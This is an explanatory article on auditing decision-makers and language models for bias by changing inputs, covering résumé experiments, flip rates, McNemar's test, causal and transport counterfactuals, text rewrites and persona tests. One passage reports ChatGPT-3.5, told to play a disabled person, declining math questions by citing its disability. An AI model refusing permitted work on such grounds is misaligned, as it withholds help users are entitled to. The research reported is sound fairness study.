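# What counterfactual input perturbation can and cannot reveal in model audits

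## How an audit by changed inputs works

An audit by changed inputs tests a decision-maker by presenting two versions of a case that differ in one feature and comparing the decisions. The feature usually signals a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. Auditors now apply the method to machine-learning models, especially language models, programs that produce text in reply to text and that companies can use to screen job applications. The method predates these models and comes from experiments on people.

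### Matched applications

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered audits of this kind in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared. Economists later sent matched pairs of trained testers, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. But the testers in a pair still differed in some ways, even when researchers matched them on height, dialect and hairstyle, and they knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending employers fictitious résumés instead of testers.

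Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly chose one of the stronger and one of the weaker résumés to carry distinctively African-American names, and gave the other two distinctively White names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which failed this check. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Résumés with White names were therefore about 50% more likely to get a callback.

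Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a far larger version, with about 83,600 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white one, and usually four pairs per job. Within 30 days the companies had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but this average concealed unequal treatment, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

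Neither experiment can show how the name affected any one application. The four résumés an employer received in 2001 described four different careers, and Kline and colleagues let work history, education and age vary at random within their pairs. They had little choice, since an employer would probably notice the same résumé under two names. Random assignment evens out these differences over thousands of applications, so the average gap is sound even though a single comparison is not. In the 2004 study, 111 employers favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the African-American ones, but nobody can tell which of those 157 choices were due to the name and which to the rest of the résumé.

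### The same input, twice

An auditor can submit an application to a model, change only the name, and submit it again in a fresh session. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination by algorithm should be easier to prove than discrimination by people, mainly because anyone with access to the algorithm can test how its decision about any candidate would have changed if a particular feature had been different. A human manager asked the same question may lie or may not know the answer.

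Auditing a model this way also takes much less time and labor than auditing people. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, recalls that the résumé study took months of collecting advertisements, faxing and setting up voicemail boxes before it yielded a single data point. He likens a later audit of a health-care algorithm to asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. That audit did not change inputs, since it compared the records of real Black and white patients who were about equally sick, but it saved labor in the same way. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed running the résumé experiment on language models. By June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of profiles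 that were identical except for the name.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) treats a model as a function from inputs to decisions. Here, the function $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a job advertisement together with an application, and returns 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. The auditor makes a counterfactual input $x'$, a copy of $x$ with one chosen feature changed. Together $x$ and $x'$ form an input pair, and the test compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$.

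A cue is the text that signals the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement ("59-year-old female"). An attribute swap changes the cue and nothing else in the input. A cue does not represent the attribute perfectly. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that some employers in their experiment may not have noticed the names or connected them with race, and that people with racially distinctive names are not typical of their group. Auditors of models can at least check directly whether a model connects the cue with the attribute. In the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to state the race and sex of the invented applicants. Some weaker models refused or returned nonsense, but the answers that models did give closely matched the intended race and sex.

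Unlike a mathematical function, a language model can return different outputs for the same input, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gaebler and colleagues found that, at the default temperature, ratings of the same applicant varied by about half a point on a five-point scale. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most likely word each time, which removes most of the variation but not necessarily all of it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assign priorities to emergency patients, therefore ran 500 unchanged cases twice at temperature zero to estimate how often a decision flips by chance.

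*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probabilities that models assign to candidate words shift between runs on different hardware and under different loads. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial between 0.2 and 0.8. Applicants on the borderline between "yes" and "no" are therefore the most likely to receive both answers across runs, even when the name stays the same.

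### Counting the changes

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs of applications, and the two applications in each pair differ only in the name. The counts below are invented.

| | Second name: yes | Second name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First name: yes** | 600 | 40 |
| **First name: no** | 25 | 335 |

In 935 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. In 40 pairs only the first name got a "yes", and in 25 only the second did. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions, in either direction, so here it is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%. The net gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The first name succeeds 640 times and the second 625 times, which gives 64.0% against 62.5% and a net gap of 1.5 points. The 600 shared approvals appear in both rates and vanish in the subtraction. Writing $b$ for the pairs that favour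 only the first name, $c$ for those that favour only the second, and $n$ for all pairs,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

The flip rate counts flips in both directions, but opposite flips cancel in the net gap. The net gap can therefore never be larger than the flip rate, and it can be zero at any flip rate. Galhotra and colleagues, who call the flip rate the causal discrimination score and the net gap the group discrimination score, built their testing tool around this difference. One of their examples is loan software that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Its group score is zero, although it applies different rules to the two groups.

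Whether the flip rate or the net gap matters more depends on who is using the audit. A rejected applicant who would have been accepted under another name can object to that flip, regardless of how other applicants fared. A regulator worried about a group's share of the jobs will look first at the net gap. Published audits also emphasize different measures, so their headline figures can't always be compared directly. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which runs base and swapped versions of 3,000 short decision scenarios, ranks its models by flip rate, while Gao and colleagues lead with the gap.

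Is 40 against 25 more than luck? The usual tool for paired yes-or-no data is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. In the version with a continuity correction, the one Gao and colleagues use, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(15-1)^2}{65} = \frac{196}{65} \approx 3.0,$$

and the corresponding p-value is about 0.08. If neither name had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about eight times in a hundred. By the customary 5% threshold the auditor has not shown a net gap.

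The test uses only the 65 discordant pairs, those in which the decisions differ, because an applicant whom the model accepts or rejects under both names provides no evidence about which name it favours. If neither name has a net advantage, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss, and the test measures how likely 65 tosses are to split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25. The resulting p-value is a poor measure of the size of the gap. Adding 9,000 pairs in which the decisions agree would shrink the flip rate to 0.65% and the net gap to 0.15 points, but the statistic would stay at 3.0. Multiplying every count by ten would leave the rates at 6.5% and 1.5 points, but the split of 400 to 250 would raise the statistic to about 34, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

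The coin-toss argument also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues ran four pairs on each job posting, so they repeated their analysis with the posting as the unit.

The "minus one" in the formula corrects for approximating whole-number counts by a smooth curve, but its value is open to doubt. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the test with and without the correction in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level may raise a false alarm up to 5% of the time. The average false alarm rate was 1.9% with the correction and 4.3% without it, so the correction makes the test miss real differences for little benefit. They advise against reporting the corrected version at all. Without the correction, the invented example gives a statistic of about 3.5 and a p-value of 0.06.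 With many hundreds of discordant pairs, the choice hardly matters.

McNemar's test detects only a net difference between the two names, which is a larger limitation that no correction removes. If 300 pairs favoured only the first name and 300 only the second, the test would find nothing, even though the decision changed with the name in 60% of cases. Analysing the flip rate would require no statistics if the model were perfectly repeatable, since one flip would prove that the output depends on the cue. With a real model, the auditor has to compare the flips with those that occur when nothing relevant has changed.

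### From a count to a verdict

Calling a flip rate or a net gap discrimination requires a further step. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that it is prohibited whether the motive is dislike or an accurate statistical generalisation. Disparate impact occurs when a rule's results disadvantage a group, whether or not the rule uses the attribute. One of their examples is a minimum running speed for police recruits, which an employer can defend by showing that the job requires it.

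Disparate impact often works through a proxy, a feature that is correlated with the attribute and can stand in for it. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a loan program that considers only income and savings. If older applicants have more of both, the program will lend to them more often, even though changing the stated age on an application would never change the result.

An attribute swap bears most directly on disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues say their experiment measures disparate treatment, and argue that an employer engages in it if the decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race, whatever the reason. Model audits are interpreted the same way, which makes it easy to draw two inferences that need separate examination.

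One inference goes from "the output changed" to "the model discriminates". Gao and colleagues make it in a definition, where a positive gap between White and Black names "indicates pro-White discrimination". The inference holds only if the attribute caused the change, rather than random variation or something else that the new name conveys. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that their names might signal social class as well as race, but found little sign of a class effect when they checked data on mothers' education. The word "discrimination" also doesn't always imply wrongdoing. Galhotra and colleagues use it for any causal dependence of the output on a chosen feature, and add that it "is not necessarily bad".

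The other inference is that a model is fair because its output did not change. Galhotra and colleagues build this into their definition of causal fairness, under which software is fair with respect to race if no two people who differ only in race receive different decisions. By that definition, the loan program that lends by income and savings is fair to every age group, though they consider its uneven results worth measuring too. Kline and colleagues are cautious about this inference even for human employers, because an audit that finds equal treatment may miss bias that appears only at a later stage of hiring, or only among applicants with qualifications that the experiment did not test.

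## Three ways to build the changed input

By swapping an attribute, an auditor can learn how a model would treat the same application with a different name or sex on it. People often want to know more, such as how the model would have treated this woman if she had been a man. As a man she might have had a different job history, height or test score, which a swap leaves unchanged. Researchers have two other methods that change such features too, working out the changes either from a theory of cause and effect or from a comparison with members of the other group.

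An invented example shows how far the results can differ. A fire brigade accepts anyone who can lift 45 kg. Men lift 50 kg on average and women 40 kg, and the weights lifted in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg. About 69% of men and 31% of women pass.

### Changing only the cue

Let $a$ be the attribute as the input states it and $x$ everything else in the input. An attribute swap compares $f(x, a)$ with $f(x, a')$. For the fire brigade, $x$ is the weight lifted, and the rule ignores $a$, so the swap changes nobody's result at any weight. For example, a woman who lifts 41 kg still fails if the auditor changes "female" to "male" on her form.

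The swap leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so the result sometimes describes hardly anyone. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Changing only his sex turns a typical man into a very atypical woman. In a medical record, the swap can produce a man with ovarian cancer. A model may have learned nothing reliable about such cases, so its output is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary women or men.

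### Carrying the change through a causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what else would have been different. They start from a causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature arises from its causes. Some of the causes are background factors $U$ that nobody observes and that the attribute does not affect. For the fire brigade one equation is enough:

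$$L = 40 + 10M + U,$$

where $L$ is the weight lifted, $M$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and $U$ is everything else that makes a person stronger or weaker than average.

The auditor then takes three steps. In abduction, the auditor infers the background factors from the observed person. A woman who lifts 41 kg must have $U = 1$. In action, the auditor sets the attribute to its new value, $M = 1$. In prediction, the auditor runs the equations forward again with the same $U$, which gives $L = 51$, so as a man she would have lifted 51 kg and passed. The model pairs any woman who lifts $w$ with a man who lifts $w + 10$, so women who lift between 35 and 45 kg, about 38% of all women, flip from "no" to "yes".

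Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $a$, every output $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute,

$$\Pr[f(X_{a}, a) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[f(X_{a'}, a') = y \mid x, a].$$

$X_{a'}$ stands for the features this person would have had if the attribute were set to $a'$ and everything that depends on it were recomputed. Both sides condition on the same observed person. The formula uses probabilities because the observed features may not determine $U$ exactly.

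They applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 American law students, using entrance-exam scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades. One of their predictors did not take race or sex as inputs, so there was no attribute to swap. Its predictions still shifted when they changed race in the causal model, because that also changed the exam scores and earlier grades. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted model gave sex almost no influence on those scores or grades. These results assume that an unobserved quantity called "knowledge" drives the exam scores and both sets of grades and is independent of race and sex, which the survey cannot confirm.

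The flip rate can depend heavily on such an assumption. Suppose that women lift $40 + U$ but men lift $50 - U$, so that whatever makes a woman strong would have made her weak as a man. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this theory predicts exactly the same results for each group as the original equation. But it pairs a woman who lifts $w$ with a man who lifts $90 - w$. Every woman who lifts less than 45 kg would then pass as a man, every woman who lifts more would fail, and the flip rate would rise from 38% to 100%. This theory is implausible, but no lifting data could rule it out, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and advise treating any causal model as provisional.

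A causal model can also produce impossible inputs. When De Lara and colleagues applied a simple linear model to the law-school data, some counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the maximum, because the model adds the same amount to everyone, including students already near the top.

Auditors who agree on the equations still have choices to make. The fire brigade's $U$ includes how well the woman slept before the test. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) keeps a person's lasting background fixed but redraws temporary disturbances, so each person gets a range of possible counterparts instead of one. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, point to an ambiguity in the counterfactual question. If one stop signal has halted two production lines, A and B, would B have kept running if A had? If someone had forced A to run, the signal would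 still have stopped B, but if A had run because the signal never came, B would have run too. Kusner and colleagues force the attribute to its new value. The distinction matters little for an attribute with no causes in the model, which is how most fairness research treats sex. It matters more for race if the model also includes the mother's race, and Kusner and colleagues would then treat her race as protected too.

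Few auditors have a causal model, so some now use a language model instead. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, make two counterfactual versions of each record in a table. In the first, they change only the attribute. In the second, a small language model, instructed to avoid stereotypes, also changes whatever it infers the attribute affected. They give the model no causal rules, so it relies on whatever causal assumptions it absorbed in training. They check the rewritten records against a causal structure that they estimate from the data, but that estimate is itself uncertain.

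### Matching people across groups

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, do without a causal theory. They match the members of one group to members of the other so that the people in each pair are as similar as possible overall. For two groups $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ people each, an optimal transport map is the one-to-one matching $G$ that minimises the average cost

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i, G(x_i)),$$

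where $c$ measures how different two people are. They add up the absolute differences over all features and square the total.

Squaring the differences matters because it can distinguish matchings that have the same average difference. For example, if three women lift 30, 40 and 50 kg and three men lift 40, 50 and 60 kg, an auditor could match them in order, with a difference of 10 kg in every pair. The auditor could also match 40 with 40 and 50 with 50, which leaves the woman who lifts 30 kg with the man who lifts 60 kg. The average difference is 10 kg either way, but the average squared difference is 100 for the ordered matching and 300 for the other. Only the woman who lifts 40 kg flips under the ordered matching, and only the woman who lifts 30 kg flips under the other.

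With a single feature, minimising squared cost always matches people in order, so the median woman is paired with the median man, and so on up and down the scale. The two groups of firefighters have equal spreads, so a woman who lifts $w$ is again paired with a counterpart who lifts $w + 10$, and women who lift between 35 and 45 kg flip. De Lara and colleagues proved that, more generally, optimal transport with squared straight-line distance gives the same counterparts as a causal model in which the attribute shifts every feature by a fixed amount. This holds provided that none of the features causes the attribute and no hidden factor influences both. The two methods can give different counterparts when the effects are less regular, for example when the attribute raises one feature by the square of another.

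The people whose decision differs from their counterpart's form what Black and colleagues call the flipset:

$$F(f, G) = \{x \in S : f(x) \neq f(G(x))\}.$$

They split it into people who do better than their counterparts and people who do worse. For each group, they compile a "transparency report", which lists how much each feature differs on average between its members and their counterparts, and how consistently the difference is in the same direction. The firefighters' report would have one line, showing that the women who flip lift 10 kg less than their counterparts.

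An exact matching covers only the people in the sample and can vary widely between samples, so Black and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it. As a control, they ran the network on two groups that did not differ in any feature the classifier used. A perfect map would have produced no flips, but the network produced 315 among 10,000 people, or about 3%.

Their policing study uses arrest data that the city of Chicago collected to predict who would be involved in a shooting. They deliberately built a biased classifier that used only age and the number of narcotics arrests, which is correlated with race. Of the 3,683 Black people it rated high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it rated low risk. Of the 37,877 it rated low risk, only 4 had white counterparts it rated high risk. Narcotics arrests ranked first in the transparency report. An attribute swap would have revealed no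 bias, because race was not among the classifier's inputs.

In the hiring study, the invented applicants have two features, work experience and hair length, and the model had been trained to hire men and women at similar rates. It hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Yet among 10,000 women, it hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired. The 1,215 were hired mostly because of their hair, which was much longer than their counterparts', and they had slightly less experience. The 715 had much less experience than their counterparts, which may be a good reason to reject them. The model had kept its hiring rates close by rewarding long hair, which put short-haired applicants of both sexes at a disadvantage. Black and colleagues conclude that it discriminates against some men.

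These numbers also provide a check on the approximation, because in any one-to-one matching the difference between the two flip counts must equal the difference between the numbers of men and women hired. The hiring difference was about 300, but the flip counts differ by 500. A second network, which mapped men to women, gave 1,075 and 774 flips, a difference of 301. The pattern is the same in both networks, but the exact size of a flipset is somewhat uncertain.

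The auditor could calculate the net gap without matching anyone, so transport adds no information about it. The flip rate and the list of who flipped and why both depend on the matching.

Transport avoids most impossible people because it draws every counterpart from the other group's actual distribution. De Lara and colleagues, for example, mapped a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a tall but believable woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. However, a believable counterpart is not necessarily the person someone would have been in the other group. In one of the policing tests, Black and colleagues matched only people whom the city's own scores put at high risk. The white people in this set were all quite young, while the Black people varied more in age. The map apparently matched some older Black people to younger white ones, and the classifier then rated the counterparts as riskier because of their youth,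 even though being white would not have made the older people younger. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) describes a compromise that moves the features one at a time in causal order, but the auditor must know that order.

Black and colleagues also compared their transport method with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues on the law-school data. The classifier's prediction flipped for 811 Black students under the causal model and 835 under transport. These similar counts are only limited evidence that the methods agree, because the classifier used race directly and had placed no Black student in the top half of the class, so every flip had to go in the same direction.

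### What the disagreement means

The fire brigade could instead ask men to lift 50 kg and women 40 kg. Half of each group would pass. This reverses every result:

| How the auditor builds the counterpart | 45 kg for everyone | 50 kg for men, 40 kg for women |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute swap | Nobody flips | Everyone who lifts 40 to 50 kg flips |
| Causal model or transport | Women at 35 to 45 kg and men at 45 to 55 kg flip | Nobody flips |

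The swap compares a man and a woman with the same lift, so it tests for disparate treatment. The single threshold passes this test, and the separate thresholds fail it. The other two constructions show whether a woman gets the same decision as a man whose standing among men matches hers among women, which is much closer to a test for disparate impact. De Lara and colleagues proved that, if nothing in the model causes the attribute or shares a hidden cause with it, a counterfactually fair rule must accept the same share of each group.

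Comparing inputs can't settle whether 45 kg is a fair requirement, because that depends on facts about firefighting. If firefighters regularly have to carry 45 kg, the brigade has a good reason to reject a woman who lifts 41 kg, regardless of what she would have lifted as a man. If 35 kg would be enough, the rule excludes capable women for no good reason, and the clean result of the swap doesn't justify it.

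An example from Kusner and colleagues has the same structure but seems to support the opposite conclusion. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Changing the race on the form doesn't change the price, yet the insurer overcharges them. Here the causal answer seems right, because the colour of the car matters only as a sign of aggression, and for these drivers it is misleading. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model the insurer can correct the error by using race as well as colour. The corrected prices are counterfactually fair, but they fail an attribute swap because changing the race on the form now changes the price.

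Kusner and colleagues define fairness more strictly than many people would. Under their definition, even a perfect forecast of loan repayment is unfair if race affects whether someone repays, because that effect may come from people being punished for things outside their control. They mention variants that allow some causal routes and forbid others, but someone must then decide which routes are acceptable. Black and colleagues make the weaker claim that a flip is a reason to investigate, since a business necessity may justify it.

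Letting the company under audit choose the matching is risky. De Lara and colleagues proved that if a classifier accepts equal shares of two groups, there is always a matching under which nobody's decision flips. If the hiring model were adjusted slightly to make its acceptance rates exactly equal, it would pass a test that used such a matching and still reward long hair. De Lara and colleagues therefore want auditors to justify their choice of matching.

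### Changing the words of a text

Text has no column for sex or race, so the auditor has to edit sentences. The simplest method is to swap words from a list. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used 50 identity terms to test a classifier that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. For short comments that human raters had judged harmless, swapping one identity term for another changed the score by 14 percentage points on average.

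Sometimes changing an identity term should change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult but "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. When they trained a classifier to ignore identity terms, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, 27 of which had an asymmetric counterpart. It also corrected 20 of the original's errors, none of which involved such a pair. To partly address the problem, they concentrated on comments that raters had judged harmless, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. Some remain, since "black power" can be harmless where "white power" is not.

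Word lists also handle grammar and context badly. Replacing "straight" with "gay" makes nonsense of "go straight home". Changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to church" leaves the word "church", which conflicts with the new identity. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had tested such methods mostly on short texts or texts with a single identity term, and proposes changing several terms together. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes, so replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" does not remove the reference to transgender athletes.

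Fryer and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite whole comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They compared four methods on 200 harmless comments that mentioned Islam. Three of the researchers rated the results, counting a rewrite as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, was still harmless and kept roughly the original meaning. By this standard, 62% of the language model's rewrites were good, compared with 85% for a word list that replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones and 33% for deleting the terms. The word list was no longer the best method on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, though it was tested on only 20 comments per topic.

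The choice of method affected the audit's result too. Fryer and colleagues used only the good rewrites to measure how much a widely used toxicity classifier's score fell when the reference to Islam was removed. The average drop was 0.08 with the word list, 0.15 with the language model and 0.17 with deletion. They suspect that the classifier raises its score by a similar amount for any religion, which a swap from Islam to Christianity cannot reveal. The methods also succeeded on different comments, which may explain part of the difference.

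A fluent rewrite can change more than the auditor intended. In one published example, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves becomes a comment about Jewish men and yarmulkes. If the score moves, the cause could be the religion or the sex. A narrower approach lets the language model choose only among words on a list, but the replacement can still change more than one attribute. The instructions in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommend turning "the young researcher" into "the senior researcher" because it sounds natural, but "senior" describes rank as much as age. The two approaches also yield test sets of different sizes. For Dutch social media posts, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) obtained 15,175 counterfactual posts when the language model chose its own replacements and 21,562 when it had to use a list.

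Recent audits try to catch bad edits automatically. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a language model change one fact in a question and then judge whether the new question is coherent. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tests software that grades call-centre workers, changes names and pronouns in transcripts and adds remarks that hint at ethnicity or disability. If an edit alters the meaning, it retries up to three times, and it keeps only the pairs that pass. This filter removes many false alarms, but it limits the audit to conversations in which identity can easily be changed without changing the content. If the software treats workers unequally mainly in the other conversations, the audit will miss it.

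## Persona substitution

The audits described so far mostly changed the person the model judges, such as a job applicant. An auditor can also change the user's identity or tell the model to adopt an identity. Researchers call both identities "personas", but the two tests measure different things.

| Whose identity changes | Example | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The person judged | "The applicant is blind. Should we interview her?" | Does our screening tool treat blind applicants differently? |
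| The user | "I am blind. How should I prepare for an interview?" | Does our chatbot serve blind users differently? |
| The model | "You are a blind person. Answer this physics question." | Does our product work differently when it plays a blind character? |

Changing the model's own identity matters to game developers, to researchers who replace survey participants with models, and to companies that give an automated assistant a character. If a hiring decision changes with the applicant's identity, the model may be treating applicants unequally. If an answer changes with the user's identity, the change could be worse service or a sensible adjustment. If performance changes with the identity the model adopts, the character affects how well the product works, but the implications for real members of the character's group are much less clear.

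### Telling the model who the user is

OpenAI ran a large test of this kind on ChatGPT, reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The paper pointed out that people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. One source was its memory, which stores details that users ask it to keep and others that it infers (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). The researchers took about 1.1 million real opening messages, covering 66 common tasks, and generated answers to them under names typical of different groups. They used only the opening message because a different answer might have led the user to reply differently.

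Open-ended answers have no "yes" or "no" to flip, so a second model, GPT-4o, compared them in pairs. The researchers hid which name had produced which answer and asked it whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. For example, ChatGPT sometimes read "ECE" as early childhood education and sometimes as electrical and computer engineering. Because Mary will sometimes get the education answer and John the engineering one by chance alone, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse pairs, where the stereotype runs the other way, from the rate of stereotyped pairs. Like the net gap, this score lets opposite differences cancel, but for GPT-4o mini reverse pairs were only about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones, so the cancellation had little effect.

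On a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Answers to different groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. The results for gender are more reliable than those for race, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with human ratings for gender but only at 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. Rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from a user-written profile. One possible reason is that OpenAI's instructions described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

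Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name cannot reveal how a model reacts to what people write about or how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, sex, ethnicity and other traits were on record. They placed each conversation before the same set of new questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, or what starting salary to expect. In some of the five subject areas, the two models they tested answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men.

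That share measures how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also chose the questions about which each model was most uncertain, and a small change to the input can easily change those answers.

The bigger difficulty is that the experiment compared conversations written by different people instead of substituting personas within the same conversation. The conversations therefore differ in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues did not separate these influences. They also note that the vast majority of Black participants came from Africa, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of race from that of region. Their experiment is good evidence that users with different conversation histories receive different answers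 to the same question, but weak evidence that "the way you talk" is the reason.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the cue. The researchers presented the same identities to seven models in six ways and compared the answers on eight tasks, separately for age, gender and race, which gives 24 comparisons per cue. When the user stated the identity, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 comparisons. They differed in only one when a name appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and in nine when the cue was a real conversation history. However, each identity had only five such conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics, so some of the nine differences may reflect the topics discussed.

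Different cues for the same trait can produce opposite results. Kearney and colleagues found that models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor and recommended lower salaries for them. Weeber and colleagues reused some of the same questions but had users state their age. Models then advised older users to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit statement as a request to take it into account, but the two studies used different models, so the cue may not be the whole explanation. Even so, an auditor who tested only one cue could report a bias against older users or in favour of them.

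A model can also help everyone but speak to them differently. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice on 30 topics. Each request opened with one of eight self-descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men (an average of 0.73 for the US-born and 0.77 for immigrants) than with older US-born women (0.40).

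This result is fragile. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests a plain count per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedging words in 30 answers to the older women and 22 or 23 in 30 answers to the younger men, a gap of about a third of a word per answer. If the averages are rates per 100 words, the gap is still only about half a word per answer. The researchers made 28 comparisons on each of four measures for each model, or 224 in all. About 11 of these would fall below the 5% threshold by chance, and the smallest p-value they report is 0.012. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they describe the study as exploratory.

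### Telling the model who to be

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, instructed four models to adopt 19 identities, such as "a religious person", and answer questions from 24 datasets in subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and programming. ChatGPT-3.5, the model they studied most closely, scored 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, it declined to answer, sometimes giving the reason that its disability prevented it from doing mathematics. When asked directly, the same model rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability.

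The effect depended on the identity and the model. ChatGPT-3.5 did no worse as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person than as the control persona, "a human". GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy on at least one dataset for 42% of the identities, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes barely helped, but giving the persona relevant expertise helped, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions.

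Later experiments gave mixed results. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, assigned 23 identities to three newer models and had them carry out multi-step tasks such as simulated housework, online shopping and a card game. The largest drop was in DeepSeek-V3's card game score, which fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the model played as someone from Africa. Cao and colleagues attribute such drops to stereotypes, but the pattern does not fit that explanation well. All six racial and geographic identities lowered Qwen3's and GPT-4o mini's scores in the card game, and among these identities, Qwen3 did worst as a White person and GPT-4o mini did worst as someone from America.

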